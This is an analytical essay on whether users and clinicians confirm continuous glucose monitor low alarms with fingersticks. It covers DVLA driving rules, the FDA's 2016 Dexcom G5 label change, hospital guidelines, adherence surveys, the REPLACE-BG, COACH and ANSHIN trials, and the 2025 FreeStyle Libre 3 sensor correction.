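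The old rule also carried a small risk. A driver whose sensor showed 3.8 mmol/L might have done a fingerstick, got 4.6 and set off. The international standard allows a meter to be wrong by about 0.8 mmol/L at that level, so the sensor could have been right. DVLA's guidance gives no accident figures that would resolve this.

Drivers still have good reasons of their own to test. Anyone who goes low on the road must stop, treat the low, and wait at least 45 minutes after glucose has returned to 5.0 mmol/L. A false alarm on a motorway can therefore delay a driver by most of an hour, which makes unneeded treatment far more disruptive than it is at home. A driver who has already pulled over, feels well and has a meter within reach would be sensible to use it.

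### Drivers who depend on the alarm

DVLA has been much less willing to relax its position on alarms. Drivers should set them above 4.0 mmol/L, and the alarms should "supplement, not replace" the driver's own awareness. A driver who comes to depend on alarms to recognise low glucose must stop driving and notify the agency. The wording before November 2025 differed but had the same effect.

The clause follows from DVLA's definition of adequate awareness of hypoglycaemia as the ability to recognise symptoms in time to stop the vehicle safely. A man who no longer feels his lows doesn't meet that definition, even if his sensor has caught every low for a year. Even the better sensors in the clinic studies missed about one low in nine. When the sensor misses a low, a driver who can't feel it has no reason to pull over and no symptoms that would conflict with the reading and prompt a fingerstick.

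The old requirement to confirm low readings dealt with compliance, but the clause deals with reliance on a silent alarm, which is surely the more serious problem for a driving authority.

This clause is hard to apply, though. According to DVLA's leaflet, most people get warning signs when glucose drops below 4 mmol/L. A driver who sets an alarm at 4.5 and eats every time it sounds may rarely drop below 4, and so may not find out whether they would still feel a low. They could become dependent on the alarm without knowing it until the sensor fails.

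The clause also gives drivers who lose awareness a reason not to report it, though they have the most to gain from an alarm. A car driver who reports it can't drive again until a doctor confirms that awareness has returned, and a bus or lorry driver loses the licence.

### How the American label changed

DVLA now tells drivers to use a sensor approved for non-adjunctive use, so it leaves the question of accuracy largely to medical device regulators. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to consider this question after Dexcom applied in September 2015 to change the label of the G5, a predecessor of the G6 and G7.

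Until then the G5 was approved only for adjunctive use. Mullally's slides for the FDA's outside advisers, *Dexcom G5 Mobile Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2016), give the example of a wearer looking back at how their body reacted to a recent treatment. The wearer was supposed to do a fingerstick before deciding what to do next. Dexcom wanted wearers to be able to decide from the current reading and its trend. Most of the debate concerned insulin doses, but the new label would also allow someone to eat sugar after a low alarm without testing first.

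The average error of Dexcom's sensors had fallen from 26% to 9% in about a decade, while the typical error for meters was 5 to 9%. When true glucose was between 40 and 60 mg/dL, 89% of the G5's readings in adults were within 15 mg/dL of it, compared with only 54% in children. Studies of meters typically found 95% or more of readings within that margin.

The FDA had no large trial of what happens when wearers stop confirming, and its staff doubted that such a trial would be worth the effort. Dexcom offered computer simulations instead. One simulation gave 50,000 virtual patients a mealtime dose of insulin based on either a meter or a sensor with realistic errors. When glucose was rising quickly, dosing from the sensor carried a higher risk of a later low than dosing from the meter, but the low alarms removed most of the extra risk. That result depended partly on the assumption that every timely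 alarm prevented the low, whereas Everett and colleagues found that real wearers sometimes ignore their alarms.

A second simulation followed virtual adults and children through two weeks of meals, corrections and lows. Those who used the sensor had more lows than those who used a meter, but spent less total time below 70 mg/dL. That benefit depended on the optional low alarms, so the case for dropping the confirming fingerstick rested heavily on people responding when the alarm went off.

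Dexcom also asked people what they would do in particular situations. Some said that if they woke at night with symptoms of low glucose but the monitor showed no low, they would ignore the symptoms and go back to sleep. Others were willing to act on a reading that had no trend arrow and followed intermittent data. Training reduced some of these mistakes. Ignoring the symptoms because of the monitor's reading is a textbook case of automation bias. Those participants needed the rule for when symptoms and readings disagree, because a rule to confirm every low reading would not have helped when the monitor wasn't showing one.

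The advisers met on 21 July 2016. According to FDA's *Brief Summary of the Clinical Chemistry and Clinical Toxicology Devices Panel Meeting* (2016), they voted 8 to 2 that the G5 was safe for the new use, 9 to 1 that it was effective, and 8 to 2 that the benefits outweighed the risks. They asked Dexcom for better training materials but saw no need to make training compulsory.

### The argument that wearers were doing it already

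More than 35 members of the public spoke in favour of changing the label that day, and many of the speakers argued that it was out of date. *FDA Panel Votes YES to Using Dexcom’s G5 CGM for Insulin Dosing*, by Runge and Brown, quotes one who urged, "Let's catch up with the times". Runge and Brown both belonged to diaTribe, a patient organisation that campaigned for the change, and both presented slides at the hearing.

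Nicholas Argento, a diabetes specialist who wore a Dexcom sensor himself, testified for the Endocrine Society (2016). He often treated himself without a fingerstick, as did over half of his patients, and he couldn't recall any harm from it. He told the panel that they did this "not because they are lazy, or non-compliant", but because they often had no practical choice. He gave the example of a barista whose alarm sounds at work. To test properly, the barista would have to wash and dry their hands, prick a finger and keep the blood out of the coffee.

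He also gave an example of a badly wrong fingerstick. A patient who worked in food preparation tested at 182 mg/dL, then washed their hands and tested again at 48. The sensor had been right. A wearer who followed the confirmation rule and believed the first result might have injected insulin.

Argento's recollection is weak evidence of safety, because his patients had a specialist with unusual expertise in sensors and some of their mishaps may never have reached him. The fact that many people skipped the fingerstick doesn't show that skipping it was safe either, but it was a better argument for letting Dexcom teach them how. While the label required a fingerstick, the company couldn't teach people to manage without one, so they learned by trial and error. Runge and Brown pointed out that under the new label, Dexcom could teach them when to distrust the sensor, for example when the trend arrow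 disappears, the data have gaps, or symptoms don't match the reading. In effect, Runge and Brown wanted to replace a rule that many wearers ignored with a narrower one that wearers might follow.

They also asked what the sensor would replace. One in three people with type 1 diabetes did three fingersticks a day or fewer, and many injected insulin without any reading. Even an imperfect sensor helps such people a lot, but the gain in safety is less clear for someone who already tested before every dose.

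Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers older Americans, would not pay for an adjunctive device. AJMC's *Dexcom Committed to Bringing CGM to Medicare Population* reports that the panel's patient representative called coverage a chief reason for the meeting and was then reminded that the FDA cannot consider cost.

The FDA (2016) approved the new label on 20 December. The agency advised wearers to interpret results based on trends and several readings in a row, and required Dexcom to run a controlled safety study in adults and children after approval.

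G5 wearers still needed at least two fingersticks a day to calibrate the monitor, according to the American College of Physicians (ACP) news item *Continuous glucose monitoring system approved to direct therapy, but daily fingersticks still* (2017). The FDA approved Abbott's FreeStyle Libre in September 2017. ACP's *CGM system approved for use without finger sticks* (2017) describes it as the first monitor that could be used for treatment decisions without fingerstick calibration.

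Calibration kept a working meter and fresh strips within reach and gave the wearer a chance twice a day to notice that the sensor had drifted, although it was never meant as a check on alarms. Without it, a person can go weeks without touching the meter, which makes a fingerstick at 3 a.m. take more effort.

### The critics' evidence

Shapiro (2017), in *Nonadjunctive Use of Continuous Glucose Monitors for Insulin Dosing*, argued that the panel had overlooked the most worrying evidence, which was in MAUDE, the FDA's database of reports about medical devices that may have failed or caused harm. Shapiro's text analysis of reports since 2015 found more than 25,000 complaints of inaccurate glucose sensors, some of which had led directly to serious outcomes. In Shapiro's view, sensors occasionally make large, unpredictable errors, so wearers should keep the alarms and trend information but still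 confirm readings with a second device.

The 25,000 complaints are hard to interpret without knowing how many people wore sensors over the period. They would be alarming from 50,000 wearers, but much less so from a million. In its approval letter, the FDA ordered Dexcom to report each year how many devices it had sold, so that the agency could work out how frequent the problems were. Some of the complaints must also have come from people who, like Argento's patient, compared an accurate sensor with an inaccurate fingerstick. And since the count covers inaccuracy of every kind, it doesn't show how often a false low alarm hurt anyone.

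Shapiro's central point holds despite these objections, because small accuracy studies are poor at finding rare faults. Dexcom's two clinical studies of the G5 included 129 people in total. If one sensor in 200 goes badly wrong and each participant wore one sensor, the chance that the studies included no bad sensor is 0.995 to the power of 129, or about 52%. Studies of this size could easily miss a fault that rare, and it could still affect thousands of people once a product sells in large numbers.

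Shapiro and the supporters of the new label disagreed mainly about what the old rule achieved. If wearers obeyed it, removing it would expose them to those rare large errors. If most of them already ignored it, as Argento's experience suggested, keeping it would protect only the minority who tested, while the rest would still skip the test and receive no instruction.

### Where the fingerstick is still the rule

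Hospitals have been slower to give up the fingerstick. NHS Highland's *Continuous glucose monitoring (CGM)*, a 2025 guideline for adult inpatients in northern Scotland, allows sensors to supplement fingersticks but not replace them. Patients who can manage their own sensor may keep using it, and when an alarm sounds, nurses should do a fingerstick and consider treatment. If a patient arrives unconscious, staff should remove the sensor and rely on fingersticks.

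Hospitals have good reasons to be stricter. Severe illness, shock and some medicines can distort sensor readings, so an alarm is less likely to be right on a ward than at home. A nurse with a meter can test quickly, and the delay does little harm when help is at the bedside. Hospitals also check the quality of their meters, and the meter readings may feed into safety systems that the diabetes team can see, whereas a reading on a patient's phone usually doesn't.

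NHS Highland's ward rule accepts a difference of up to 20% between the meter and the sensor. The two can therefore agree under the rule even when only one shows a low, for example when the meter reads 3.6 mmol/L and the sensor reads 4.2.

Ireland's health service has a more relaxed guideline for adults in hospitals and clinics (HSE, 2025). When a patient has symptoms of low glucose, staff should do a fingerstick if they have a meter to hand, and treat the patient anyway if they don't. If the patient wears a sensor, staff should confirm its reading when it doesn't match the symptoms. Fifteen minutes after treatment, they may use the meter or the sensor to check whether glucose has recovered. The sensor is riskier for this check, because its lag could lead staff to give more sugar than the patient needs.

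The strictest wording concerns people who get low glucose after weight-loss surgery. Yang and Tan (2026), in *Post-bariatric hypoglycaemia*, write that a fingerstick or a blood test from a vein "remains mandatory" when these patients have symptoms or a low sensor reading. After a gastric bypass, food reaches the small intestine very fast, so glucose rises sharply, the body releases too much insulin, and glucose then falls too far, usually one to four hours after a meal.

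The caution makes sense because unneeded sugar is more harmful to these patients. A sweet drink can trigger the same insulin surge and cause the low it was meant to treat. Once a test has confirmed the low, Yang and Tan advise 10 to 15 grams of fast-acting carbohydrate, another fingerstick after 15 minutes, and then a snack that releases glucose slowly.

Doctors also need the measurement for diagnosis. Sensors detect low glucose in up to 75% of people after this kind of surgery, and it is unclear how much these lows matter without symptoms. Diagnosis requires a blood glucose below 3.0 mmol/L and symptoms that go away when glucose rises. False lows from a sensor could lead to treatment for a condition the patient doesn't have.

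Yet Yang and Tan are not entirely consistent. Earlier in the same review, they call a fingerstick "advisable" when the sensor and the symptoms disagree, or when a doctor needs to document a significant low. This is much weaker than calling it "mandatory" for every low reading. A patient could be told either rule, depending on which passage their doctor had in mind.

### Closed-loop advice: treat first, test afterwards

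People who use a hybrid closed-loop system, in which an algorithm adjusts the insulin pump from sensor readings, get nearly the opposite advice. *Hybrid Closed Loop*, a leaflet from the Association of British Clinical Diabetologists (ABCD), contains the line "Try to trust the system!!" The pump has probably stopped insulin before the low-glucose alarm sounds, so the wearer needs less sugar than usual, about 5 to 10 grams. Eating more may start a cycle in which glucose rises, the algorithm adds insulin, and glucose falls too low again.

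ABCD emphasizes trust but still calls for a fingerstick 10 to 15 minutes after the wearer takes sugar, along with a check of the sensor's arrow. If glucose is still low or not rising, the wearer takes more sugar and checks again.

The previous section's reasoning could support testing first. With insulin already off, a short delay is less dangerous, and unneeded sugar is more harmful because the pump may respond with insulin. ABCD reduces that harm by making the dose of sugar smaller, which is easier for a tired or confused person than testing before eating.

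A fingerstick taken when the alarm sounds would come too late to prevent one effect of a false low. If the sensor is reading low because the wearer is lying on it, the pump may already have withheld insulin the person needed, without anyone confirming the reading. The test would at least help explain why glucose is about to rise.

The later fingerstick is a less reliable check on whether the alarm was correct, because the wearer has eaten sugar by then. If the meter shows 5.5 mmol/L 15 minutes after the sugar, the person is out of danger, but the alarm may have been false or the sugar may have raised their glucose.

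## Whether users and clinicians make the check

To follow ABCD's leaflet, someone who has just eaten sugar at 3 a.m. must stay awake for another 10 or 15 minutes and then prick a finger. The evidence on what people actually do is uneven. Some researchers asked people what they would do in a hypothetical situation. Others asked what they usually do, and the answers depend on memory and willingness to admit breaking a rule. A few trials and hospital studies counted fingersticks, but the counts seldom show what prompted each test. None of the studies below matched a wearer's alarms with the test times stored in their meter, so the share of low alarms that people confirm can only be inferred.

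### While the label still required a fingerstick

Before the 2016 hearing, FDA staff already assumed that wearers were breaking the rule. Their briefing paper, quoted by the trade news site MassDevice, refers to "significant numbers" of users dosing insulin from sensor readings. Dexcom (2016) wrote "many" in its slides for the hearing. Neither is an estimate, and Argento's more definite "over half" describes one specialist's patients.

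The slides include a count of fingersticks from DIaMonD, a trial that compared adjunctive sensor use with a meter alone in 157 people. Sensor users went from 5.1 fingersticks a day to 3.6. They could have followed the label and still tested less, even though confirming every alarm would have given them new reasons to test. The label required a fingerstick only before treatment, so wearers could look at the screen instead of doing the tests they used to do out of curiosity or worry. According to Dexcom, users looked at the screen about 30 times a day.

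Still, someone who averaged 3.6 tests a day and tested before each of three meals would have had only about four tests a week left for alarms, bedtime, driving and exercise. One or two low alarms a day is common with the threshold at 70 mg/dL. At that rate, either wearers left most alarms unconfirmed or they skipped mealtime tests, and the average is consistent with both.

Dexcom also showed the panel a 2014 survey of 932 people on why people skip fingersticks in general. In it, 42% blamed the time and hassle, 27% the pain, and 18% the attention the test attracts. These drawbacks could deter even a person who knows that the sensor is sometimes wrong.

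Diabetes Digest's *How is continuous glucose monitoring data being used* (2015) summarises the most detailed survey from this period, by Pettus, Price and Edelman. They questioned 222 people with type 1 diabetes who used a Dexcom sensor every day, three-quarters of them with an insulin pump. In one scenario, they asked how much insulin people would take after four hours without food or insulin, with a sensor reading of 220 mg/dL and a target of 120. They specified that a fingerstick had confirmed the 220, so the answers can't show how many people would have skipped the fingerstick.

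In the survey reported in *Use of Glucose Rate of Change Arrows to Adjust Insulin Therapy* (2016), researchers varied the arrow that shows how fast glucose is changing. With two arrows up, the recommended dose was 20% above the usual correction, but respondents would have added 140% on average, with answers ranging from 0 to 600%. If the usual correction is 2 units, the recommended dose is 2.4 units, the average answer 4.8 and the highest 14. People on pumps and people on injections gave similar answers. One fingerstick can confirm the glucose number but not the arrow, so even respondents who followed the fingerstick rule would have based much of their dose on sensor data they had not checked.

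These users also ignored other instructions. The sensor was approved for seven days, but 57% tried to make it last longer, and 32% wore it for more than 11 days. They evidently relied on their own judgement of when the device was working.

### After the label changed

Once the label allowed people to dose from the sensor alone, nearly all the participants in one American trial did so. The CITY trial recruited 153 people aged 14 to 24 with type 1 diabetes and average glucose well above target. For 26 weeks, about half wore a Dexcom G5 and the rest used a meter. Both groups then wore a G6 for another 26 weeks. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Provides Durable Glycemic Benefit in Adolescents and Young Adults* (Miller, Bauza and colleagues, 2023) reports that 97% of each group were dosing insulin without a confirming fingerstick at the end of the year. The group that started with a meter had used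 a sensor for only six months by then, so six months was evidently long enough for people to stop confirming their readings.

This is poor evidence that the participants were careless. The label permitted fewer fingersticks, and the G6 no longer needed calibration. At every visit, the researchers also encouraged this by giving sensor users a handout that listed fewer fingersticks among the benefits.

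The 97% figure describes a general practice, not the share of doses that went unchecked. A teenager who relied on the sensor for hundreds of doses but tested one implausible reading would presumably still count. In *Adolescent- and Young Adult-Reported Outcomes and Use of Continuous Glucose Monitoring Features*, Messer, Bauza and colleagues (2023) apply the same figure to "diabetes management decisions" in general and don't single out low alarms. Still, people who inject insulin without a fingerstick seem unlikely to insist on one before drinking juice, since a mistake with insulin is much more dangerous.

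The REPLACE trial gave Abbott's original FreeStyle Libre to adults with type 2 diabetes on intensive insulin treatment, and 139 of them continued into a six-month extension. Over the full year, their average fell from 3.9 fingersticks a day to 0.2, or about one every five days, according to *A review of flash glucose monitoring in type 2 diabetes* (Krakauer, Botero and colleagues, 2021). One of the review's authors worked for Abbott. The standard deviation was 0.6, three times the average, so most people probably hardly tested at all while a few kept testing. During the extension, participants scanned the sensor about seven times a day, so they were checking their glucose more often than before.

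REPLACE can't show how people respond to an alarm, because the original Libre didn't have one. It was a "flash" monitor, which showed a reading only when the wearer held a reader or phone against it. A woman who scans because she feels shaky has already decided to check, and she uses the scan instead of a fingerstick.

### People who still test

Families affected by congenital hyperinsulinism behave very differently. In this rare condition the pancreas releases insulin when it shouldn't, causing severe and repeated low blood sugar and carrying a 33 to 50% risk of lasting neurological disability. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring in the Management of Congenital Hyperinsulinism* (Couch, Pearson and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of British parents, patients and teachers. Of those who responded, 70% said they always used a meter to confirm the accuracy of sensor readings.

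Respondents can't have meant every reading. In the same survey, 86% said they looked at the sensor one to five times an hour, and 74% said they did fewer fingersticks than before they had it. Someone who confirmed even one reading an hour would need 24 fingersticks a day. They more likely meant that they tested before acting on a reading, or whenever one looked low. The replies were anonymous, but the specialists treating the child sent out the survey, so some respondents may also have given the answer they thought the clinic wanted.

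Doubt about the sensor explains the difference in testing better than high stakes do. The risk that a missed low could injure a child's brain is a reason to act on an alarm, but not to test before giving sugar, because delay is more dangerous too. Only 58% of respondents were happy with the sensor's accuracy, and Couch and colleagues cite earlier studies in which sensors missed a worrying share of lows in these patients. A parent who has seen a sensor miss lows may test when it reads normal as well as when it reads low. Most parents (82%) also said the condition caused lows without symptoms, so they couldn't rely on the child to complain.

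Doubt also prompts ordinary users to test. Wilde's *Ascensia Survey Results* describes a 2023 survey of 453 sensor users, mostly British and mostly with type 1 diabetes. Sixty-one per cent said they did a fingerstick when unsure whether a reading was accurate, and 39% said they did one when a new sensor had not yet settled down. Only 13% tested to decide on an insulin dose, which fits the CITY result, and 22% never tested. Ascensia, which commissioned the survey, sells blood glucose meters and had an interest in finding that people still need them. Fewer than half of the 980 people who started the questionnaire submitted it.

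A further 28% tested when glucose was rising or falling quickly. This is reasonable because the sensor's lag matters most then, but the lag also makes it harder to tell whether the sensor is faulty.

Wilde reports that long-term sensor users were more likely to do fingersticks than new users, though one would expect people to test less as they get used to a sensor. Among people who had used one for less than a year, 34% did no fingersticks, compared with 20% of those with more than two years' experience. There were only 62 newcomers, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger. Long-term users may have met more bad sensors. They may also have learned to manage diabetes with a meter and kept the habit, while newcomers may never have relied on one. A survey taken at one point in time can't separate these explanations.

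Many users think some sensors are more accurate than others. Bispham, Grady and colleagues surveyed 605 current and former users through T1D Exchange, an American diabetes research organisation, for *Patient Perspectives on Factors Affecting CGM Accuracy, Utility and Decision Making*. Ninety per cent said most of their sensors were accurate, but 42% thought accuracy varied from one sensor to the next, and 26% agreed that poor sensors often affected their confidence in dosing insulin.

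If that is right, it makes sense to test each sensor occasionally rather than each alarm. A reader who commented on the survey called sensor values good enough for dosing, "yet not reliable enough to skip morning validation". With one fingerstick at breakfast, when glucose is fairly steady, the wearer can judge how far to trust that sensor for the rest of the day. This takes much less effort than confirming every alarm, and wearers are more likely to do it than to test at 3 a.m. But it won't catch a compression low the following night.

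People also report testing more when asked about lows. Dickinson and Litchman surveyed 394 adults who had diabetes, mainly type 1, or cared for someone with it. Healio's *Survey reveals how hypoglycemia is referred to, treated in real world* (2020) reports that the sensor users described using the alarm and then confirming with a fingerstick. The article gives no percentage, so this could be a near-universal habit or just a common answer. On average, respondents began treating at 72 mg/dL but didn't feel low until about 64, so the alarm or meter must have prompted many of them to treat before they had symptoms.

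Training probably explains much of the difference between the families with hyperinsulinism and the young people in CITY. Doctors who treat hyperinsulinism still regard the meter as the standard and the sensor as an addition, whereas the CITY researchers promoted the sensor as a way to avoid fingersticks. Each group largely did as its clinicians advised. Many users get little advice of either kind. In the British survey *Is Continuous Glucose Monitoring Underappreciated in the UK*, fewer than half of respondents had received guidance from their diabetes team on interpreting sensor data. Among people who paid for their own sensors, 30.1% had received no support from the team, compared with 2.8% of those with full funding.

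### Alarms that get no response

A person who sleeps through an alarm, or has turned it off, neither checks nor treats. At the end of CITY, 91% of participants who had worn a sensor all year had the low alert, the one that matters most, switched on, compared with 80% of those who had worn one for six months. Leaving it off is less risky than it may seem, at least on Dexcom's devices, because the G5 had a separate alarm at 55 mg/dL that the user could not reset. That alarm repeated every five minutes until the wearer acknowledged it or glucose rose.

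By contrast, almost all the daily users in the Pettus survey had set their low alert between 60 and 100 mg/dL and accepted the extra alarms that came with it. *Real-World Evidence and Glycemic Improvement Using Dexcom G6 Features* links heavier use of alerts with better glucose control, though people who take more care of their diabetes may simply use more of the features.

In comments at T1D Exchange, users describe problems with alarms at night. One person finds the pump's sound and vibration weak and the phone only a little louder, and writes, "I still sleep through it many nights." Another, who has insomnia, leaves the high and low alerts off and relies on a partner who recognises night-time lows, but would use the alerts if living alone. A third set the alarms to vibrate because they were disturbing a spouse and a cat. These comments can't show how common such problems are, but they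 suggest that sharing a bedroom can affect how people set their alarms.

Everett and colleagues provide the best figures on ignored alarms. They found that 31% of 838 adults overall often or always ignored them, but the rate differed greatly between types of equipment.

| Share of users reporting this | Sensor only | Sensor and manual pump | Sensor and automated pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms several times a day | 32% | 35% | 49% |
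| Alarms often or always annoying | 28% | 37% | 41% |
| Often or always ignore alarms | 20% | 27% | 37% |
| Often or always overcorrect lows | 26% | 33% | 34% |
| Alarms often or always an important safety feature | 76% | 70% | 68% |

Automated pumps add alarms, for example when insulin stops flowing or the algorithm can't work out a safe dose. One low can also set off the pump, the phone and a smartwatch, and the user has to dismiss each one. After adjustment for age, gender and years with diabetes, the odds of ignoring alarms more often were 1.86 times as high for automated-pump users as for people with a sensor alone. Those odds fell by about 3% with each year of age.

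The survey doesn't establish that more alarms cause people to ignore them, since people answered it only once. Some of the difference may be sensible, because an automated pump has often cut off insulin before the low alarm sounds. "Ignoring" is also vague. A man who glances at his phone, sees 69 with a level arrow and dismisses the alarm might say he ignored it, even though he checked the reading before deciding.

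More troublingly, 32% of respondents across all the equipment said they often or always overcorrected lows in response to alerts, and another 44% said they sometimes did. Overcorrection here includes cutting insulin too far as well as eating unnecessarily. People who habitually eat too much after an alarm have more reason than others to do a fingerstick first.

### Nurses and doctors

Hospitals record bedside glucose tests, so studies of nurses can count tests instead of relying on recollection. Nurses seem to have kept using the meter, though less often, when patients wore sensors. *The Role of Remote Glucose Management Using Real-time Continuous Glucose Monitoring Systems* covers intensive care patients with COVID-19, whose sensors let staff follow glucose without entering the room. In four studies, nurses did on average 57% fewer bedside tests than the hospitals' guidelines called for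 without a sensor. In one of them, tests fell from 12 on the first day to 7 on the second and kept falling until the fifth, as nurses gained experience with the sensor.

When nurses departed from the new testing schedules, they tended to test more often than required. In one study, some nurses exceeded the guidelines for how often to test alongside the sensor, and by the second day testing had fallen by only a third. In another, the average rose from 5.5 tests a day to 6.9, even though half the patients had fewer tests than before. The review attributes the rise partly to nurses' unfamiliarity with the sensors and distrust of them, and also mentions that nurses were spending long periods in the room for other care. A nurse already at the bedside in protective clothing can do a fingerstick with almost no extra effort, so some of those tests were probably worthwhile even if the schedule didn't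 require them.

A nurse may test a patient seven times a day and still omit the one test that the protocol required, such as when glucose was falling fast, so the total number of tests doesn't measure adherence. *Association of continuous glucose monitoring with in-hospital adverse outcomes* describes a protocol that required staff to confirm some sensor readings with a blood test before changing treatment. The requirement applied if the patient was in shock, had severe swelling, was on high doses of drugs to raise blood pressure, or had rapidly changing glucose, or if staff suspected a fault. The paper describes the procedure, but measuring adherence would require the number of occasions that called for a test and the number on which staff did one.

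Adherence to older glucose protocols, which did not involve sensors, gives some reason to doubt that clinicians will make the check. Demirkiran and Byelyalov examined the records of 453 intensive care patients in Istanbul, with 22,220 glucose measurements, and presented the results at the *37th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine* (2017). Only 24% of the measurements were taken at the time the protocol specified, and 57.8% of treatments followed it. The 24% doesn't mean that nurses skipped three-quarters of the tests, because some could have been early or late. *Prospective evaluation of a dynamic insulin infusion algorithm* cites adherence rates of 55 to 88% for nurses following new protocols, with better results when the protocol was simple or computerised and the staff had confidence in it. A rule is not simple if it requires a nurse to judge whether the patient's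 swelling is "substantial" before deciding whether to test.

Even less is known about doctors. In *Knowledge, attitude and practice on continuous glucose monitoring*, a survey of 126 clinicians across India, 82.5% said they used sensor data to modify treatment. This would suggest misplaced trust only if the sensors read consistently low or high. A doctor who lowers a patient's evening insulin after reviewing two weeks of readings is acting on a pattern, which a fingerstick in the clinic would neither confirm nor refute.

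There is therefore little evidence that clinicians trust glucose sensors too much, and the bedside counts suggest, if anything, that they trust them too little. But most of those counts come from nurses' first months with an unfamiliar device, during a pandemic. Nurses who have seen sensor readings match the meter for several years may behave more like the young people in CITY.

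## What happens when the check is dropped: trials and a sensor failure

When the FDA's advisers voted in 2016, no trial had directly tested whether skipping the fingerstick leaves people worse off. *REPLACE-BG* (Aleppo, Ruedy, Riddlesworth and colleagues, 2017) reported the first such trial about two months after the agency changed the label.

By then many users were already skipping some fingersticks. Aleppo and colleagues mention a survey of 999 adult sensor users in an American clinic registry, of whom only 26% always did a fingerstick before taking insulin. They also report that half of the 222 respondents to the Pettus survey said they would treat a low alert at night without testing first.

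### The REPLACE-BG trial

The researchers recruited adults with type 1 diabetes at 14 American clinics. All of them used insulin pumps, and all wore a Dexcom G4 Platinum, a predecessor of the G5. A computer assigned 149 people to rely on the sensor alone for 26 weeks and 77 to confirm its readings with a meter. (REPLACE, the trial of Abbott's flash monitor, was a separate study of people with type 2 diabetes.)

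People in the confirming group were supposed to do a fingerstick whenever they took a dose of insulin, treated or tried to prevent a low, or went to bed. The other group was supposed to act on the sensor reading. If it was low, they were supposed to take sugar straight away and do a fingerstick only if the reading had not begun to rise 20 minutes later.

| | Sensor alone | Sensor and fingersticks |
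|---|---|---|
| Fingersticks per day | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| Time at 70–180 mg/dL before the trial | 63% | 65% |
| Time at 70–180 mg/dL during the trial | 63% | 65% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL before the trial (median) | 2.9% | 3.6% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL during the trial (median) | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| Severe lows | 0 | 1 |

The researchers had decided in advance to call the sensor alone "noninferior" if it reduced the time people spent between 70 and 180 mg/dL by less than 7.5 percentage points, or a little under two hours a day. After adjustment, the difference between the groups was zero, and a reduction of more than 2 points, or half an hour a day, was unlikely given the data.

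The same sensors guided the treatment and measured the result, so their readings wouldn't reveal the effects of a steady sensor error. The researchers also sent blood to a laboratory for HbA1c, a test that reflects average glucose over the previous two or three months, and it didn't change in either group. Nobody in the trial had ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood when the body has too little insulin.

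*How data drift impacts the safety and interpretability of machine learning models* points out that the G4 was also noisier than its successors. If people did well without confirming its readings, they should do at least as well with a better sensor that is working properly.

The name "sensor alone" is slightly misleading. Both groups had to calibrate the sensor with two fingersticks a day, which leaves 0.8 other tests a day in the sensor-alone group and 3.4 in the other. People in the sensor-alone group also had to do a fingerstick when a low would not rise, during the first 12 hours of a new sensor, on days of illness, and in the four hours after a dose of paracetamol. They also had to do one when they had symptoms of a low that the sensor didn't show, when they took insulin with the sensor reading above 250 mg/dL, and when readings stayed above 300. REPLACE-BG therefore compared a broad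 confirmation rule with a narrow one, and the narrow one worked as well.

### Who was missing from the trial

The researchers excluded anyone who had had a seizure or lost consciousness from low glucose in the past three years, or had needed another person's help with a low in the past year. They also excluded people with significantly impaired awareness of lows and people whose glucose was below 60 mg/dL more than 10% of the time.

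At the average rate Choudhary and Amiel give for adults with type 1 diabetes, 1.3 severe lows per person per year, the sensor-alone group would have had about 97 in six months. It had none. The sensors may have prevented a few, but most of the difference must come from the exclusions, which left people who hardly ever have severe lows. The comparison of none with one is therefore almost useless as evidence on severe lows. With no events among 149 people, the true risk could still have been as high as 2% in six months.

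It is hard to guess how the excluded people would have fared. Frequent lows would strengthen the case for eating sugar at once, but people with impaired awareness couldn't be counted on to test when their symptoms and the sensor disagreed.

The trial also selected for diligent people. Before randomisation, participants had to show that they could average at least four fingersticks a day, and 24 people dropped out because they didn't test enough. Those who remained were practised with a meter and likely to use it when something looked odd. Aleppo and colleagues call for further studies in young people, people with impaired awareness of hypoglycaemia and less conscientious adults. People in all three groups now use sensors without confirming the readings.

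### Studies without a confirming group

Two later studies included some of these people. Beck, Kelly and Price (2022), in *Non-adjunctive continuous glucose monitoring for control of hypoglycaemia (COACH)*, reported on 519 adults who took insulin and were new to real-time sensors. About a third of them had impaired awareness of lows. The participants based their insulin doses on fingersticks for six months, then on a Dexcom G5 sensor for the next six. Lows that required another person's help, or that caused a seizure or loss of consciousness, fell from 0.08 per person in the first half (roughly 40 episodes) to 0.03 in the second (roughly 15).

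The fall was probably not chance, but the sensor gave participants several things at once, including alarms, trend arrows and a reading every few minutes. A group that also confirmed the sensor's readings might have done just as well, or better. COACH is good evidence that a person with only a meter should get a sensor, but weak evidence that a person with a sensor should stop using the meter, because nobody in the study was asked to use both as the old label required. All the participants also went through the two halves of the study in the same order, and the results cover only those who finished.

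*Assessing non‐adjunctive CGM safety at home and in new markets (ANSHIN)* (Chao, Andrade and colleagues, 2023) was a smaller study of people whose diabetes was much less well controlled. It enrolled 77 adults with type 1 or type 2 diabetes, 44% of them aged 65 or over. For 20 days, participants wore a Dexcom G6 that hid its readings and based their treatment on fingersticks. For the next 16 weeks, they could see the readings and were told to act on them unless they didn't match symptoms or expectations. Study staff didn't teach them how to interpret the data. Time between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 34% to 47%, and time below 70 didn't change significantly.

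Chao and colleagues report a 74% fall in the rate of severe lows, but they calculated it from only seven events, three in the 20 days and four in the 16 weeks. If the true rate had not changed, a split at least this favourable to the sensor would occur about one time in eleven.

The participants' history makes the fall in severe lows look even less certain. Only three of the 77 had had a severe low in the six months before they enrolled. If each had one, the rate was about 8 per 100 person-years, compared with 67 during the 20 days of fingersticks and 18 with the sensor. The history may be incomplete, but 20 days is a very short baseline for a rare event, and those days may have been an unlucky stretch.

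Most of ANSHIN's authors and two of COACH's three worked for Dexcom. The lack of a group that confirmed readings by fingerstick is a more serious problem, because it would remain even if every figure were right. ANSHIN does have one advantage over COACH and REPLACE-BG. Its sensor, the G6, needs no routine calibration, so its participants had no scheduled fingersticks and came closest to the way people now use sensors.

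### The FreeStyle Libre 3 failure

On 24 November 2025, Abbott (2025) announced that some FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could show glucose as lower than it was. The company had traced the fault to one of several production lines. The correction covered about 3 million sensors in the United States, and Abbott estimated that about half had already expired or been used. It asked customers to look up their serial numbers, throw away any affected sensor and claim a free replacement.

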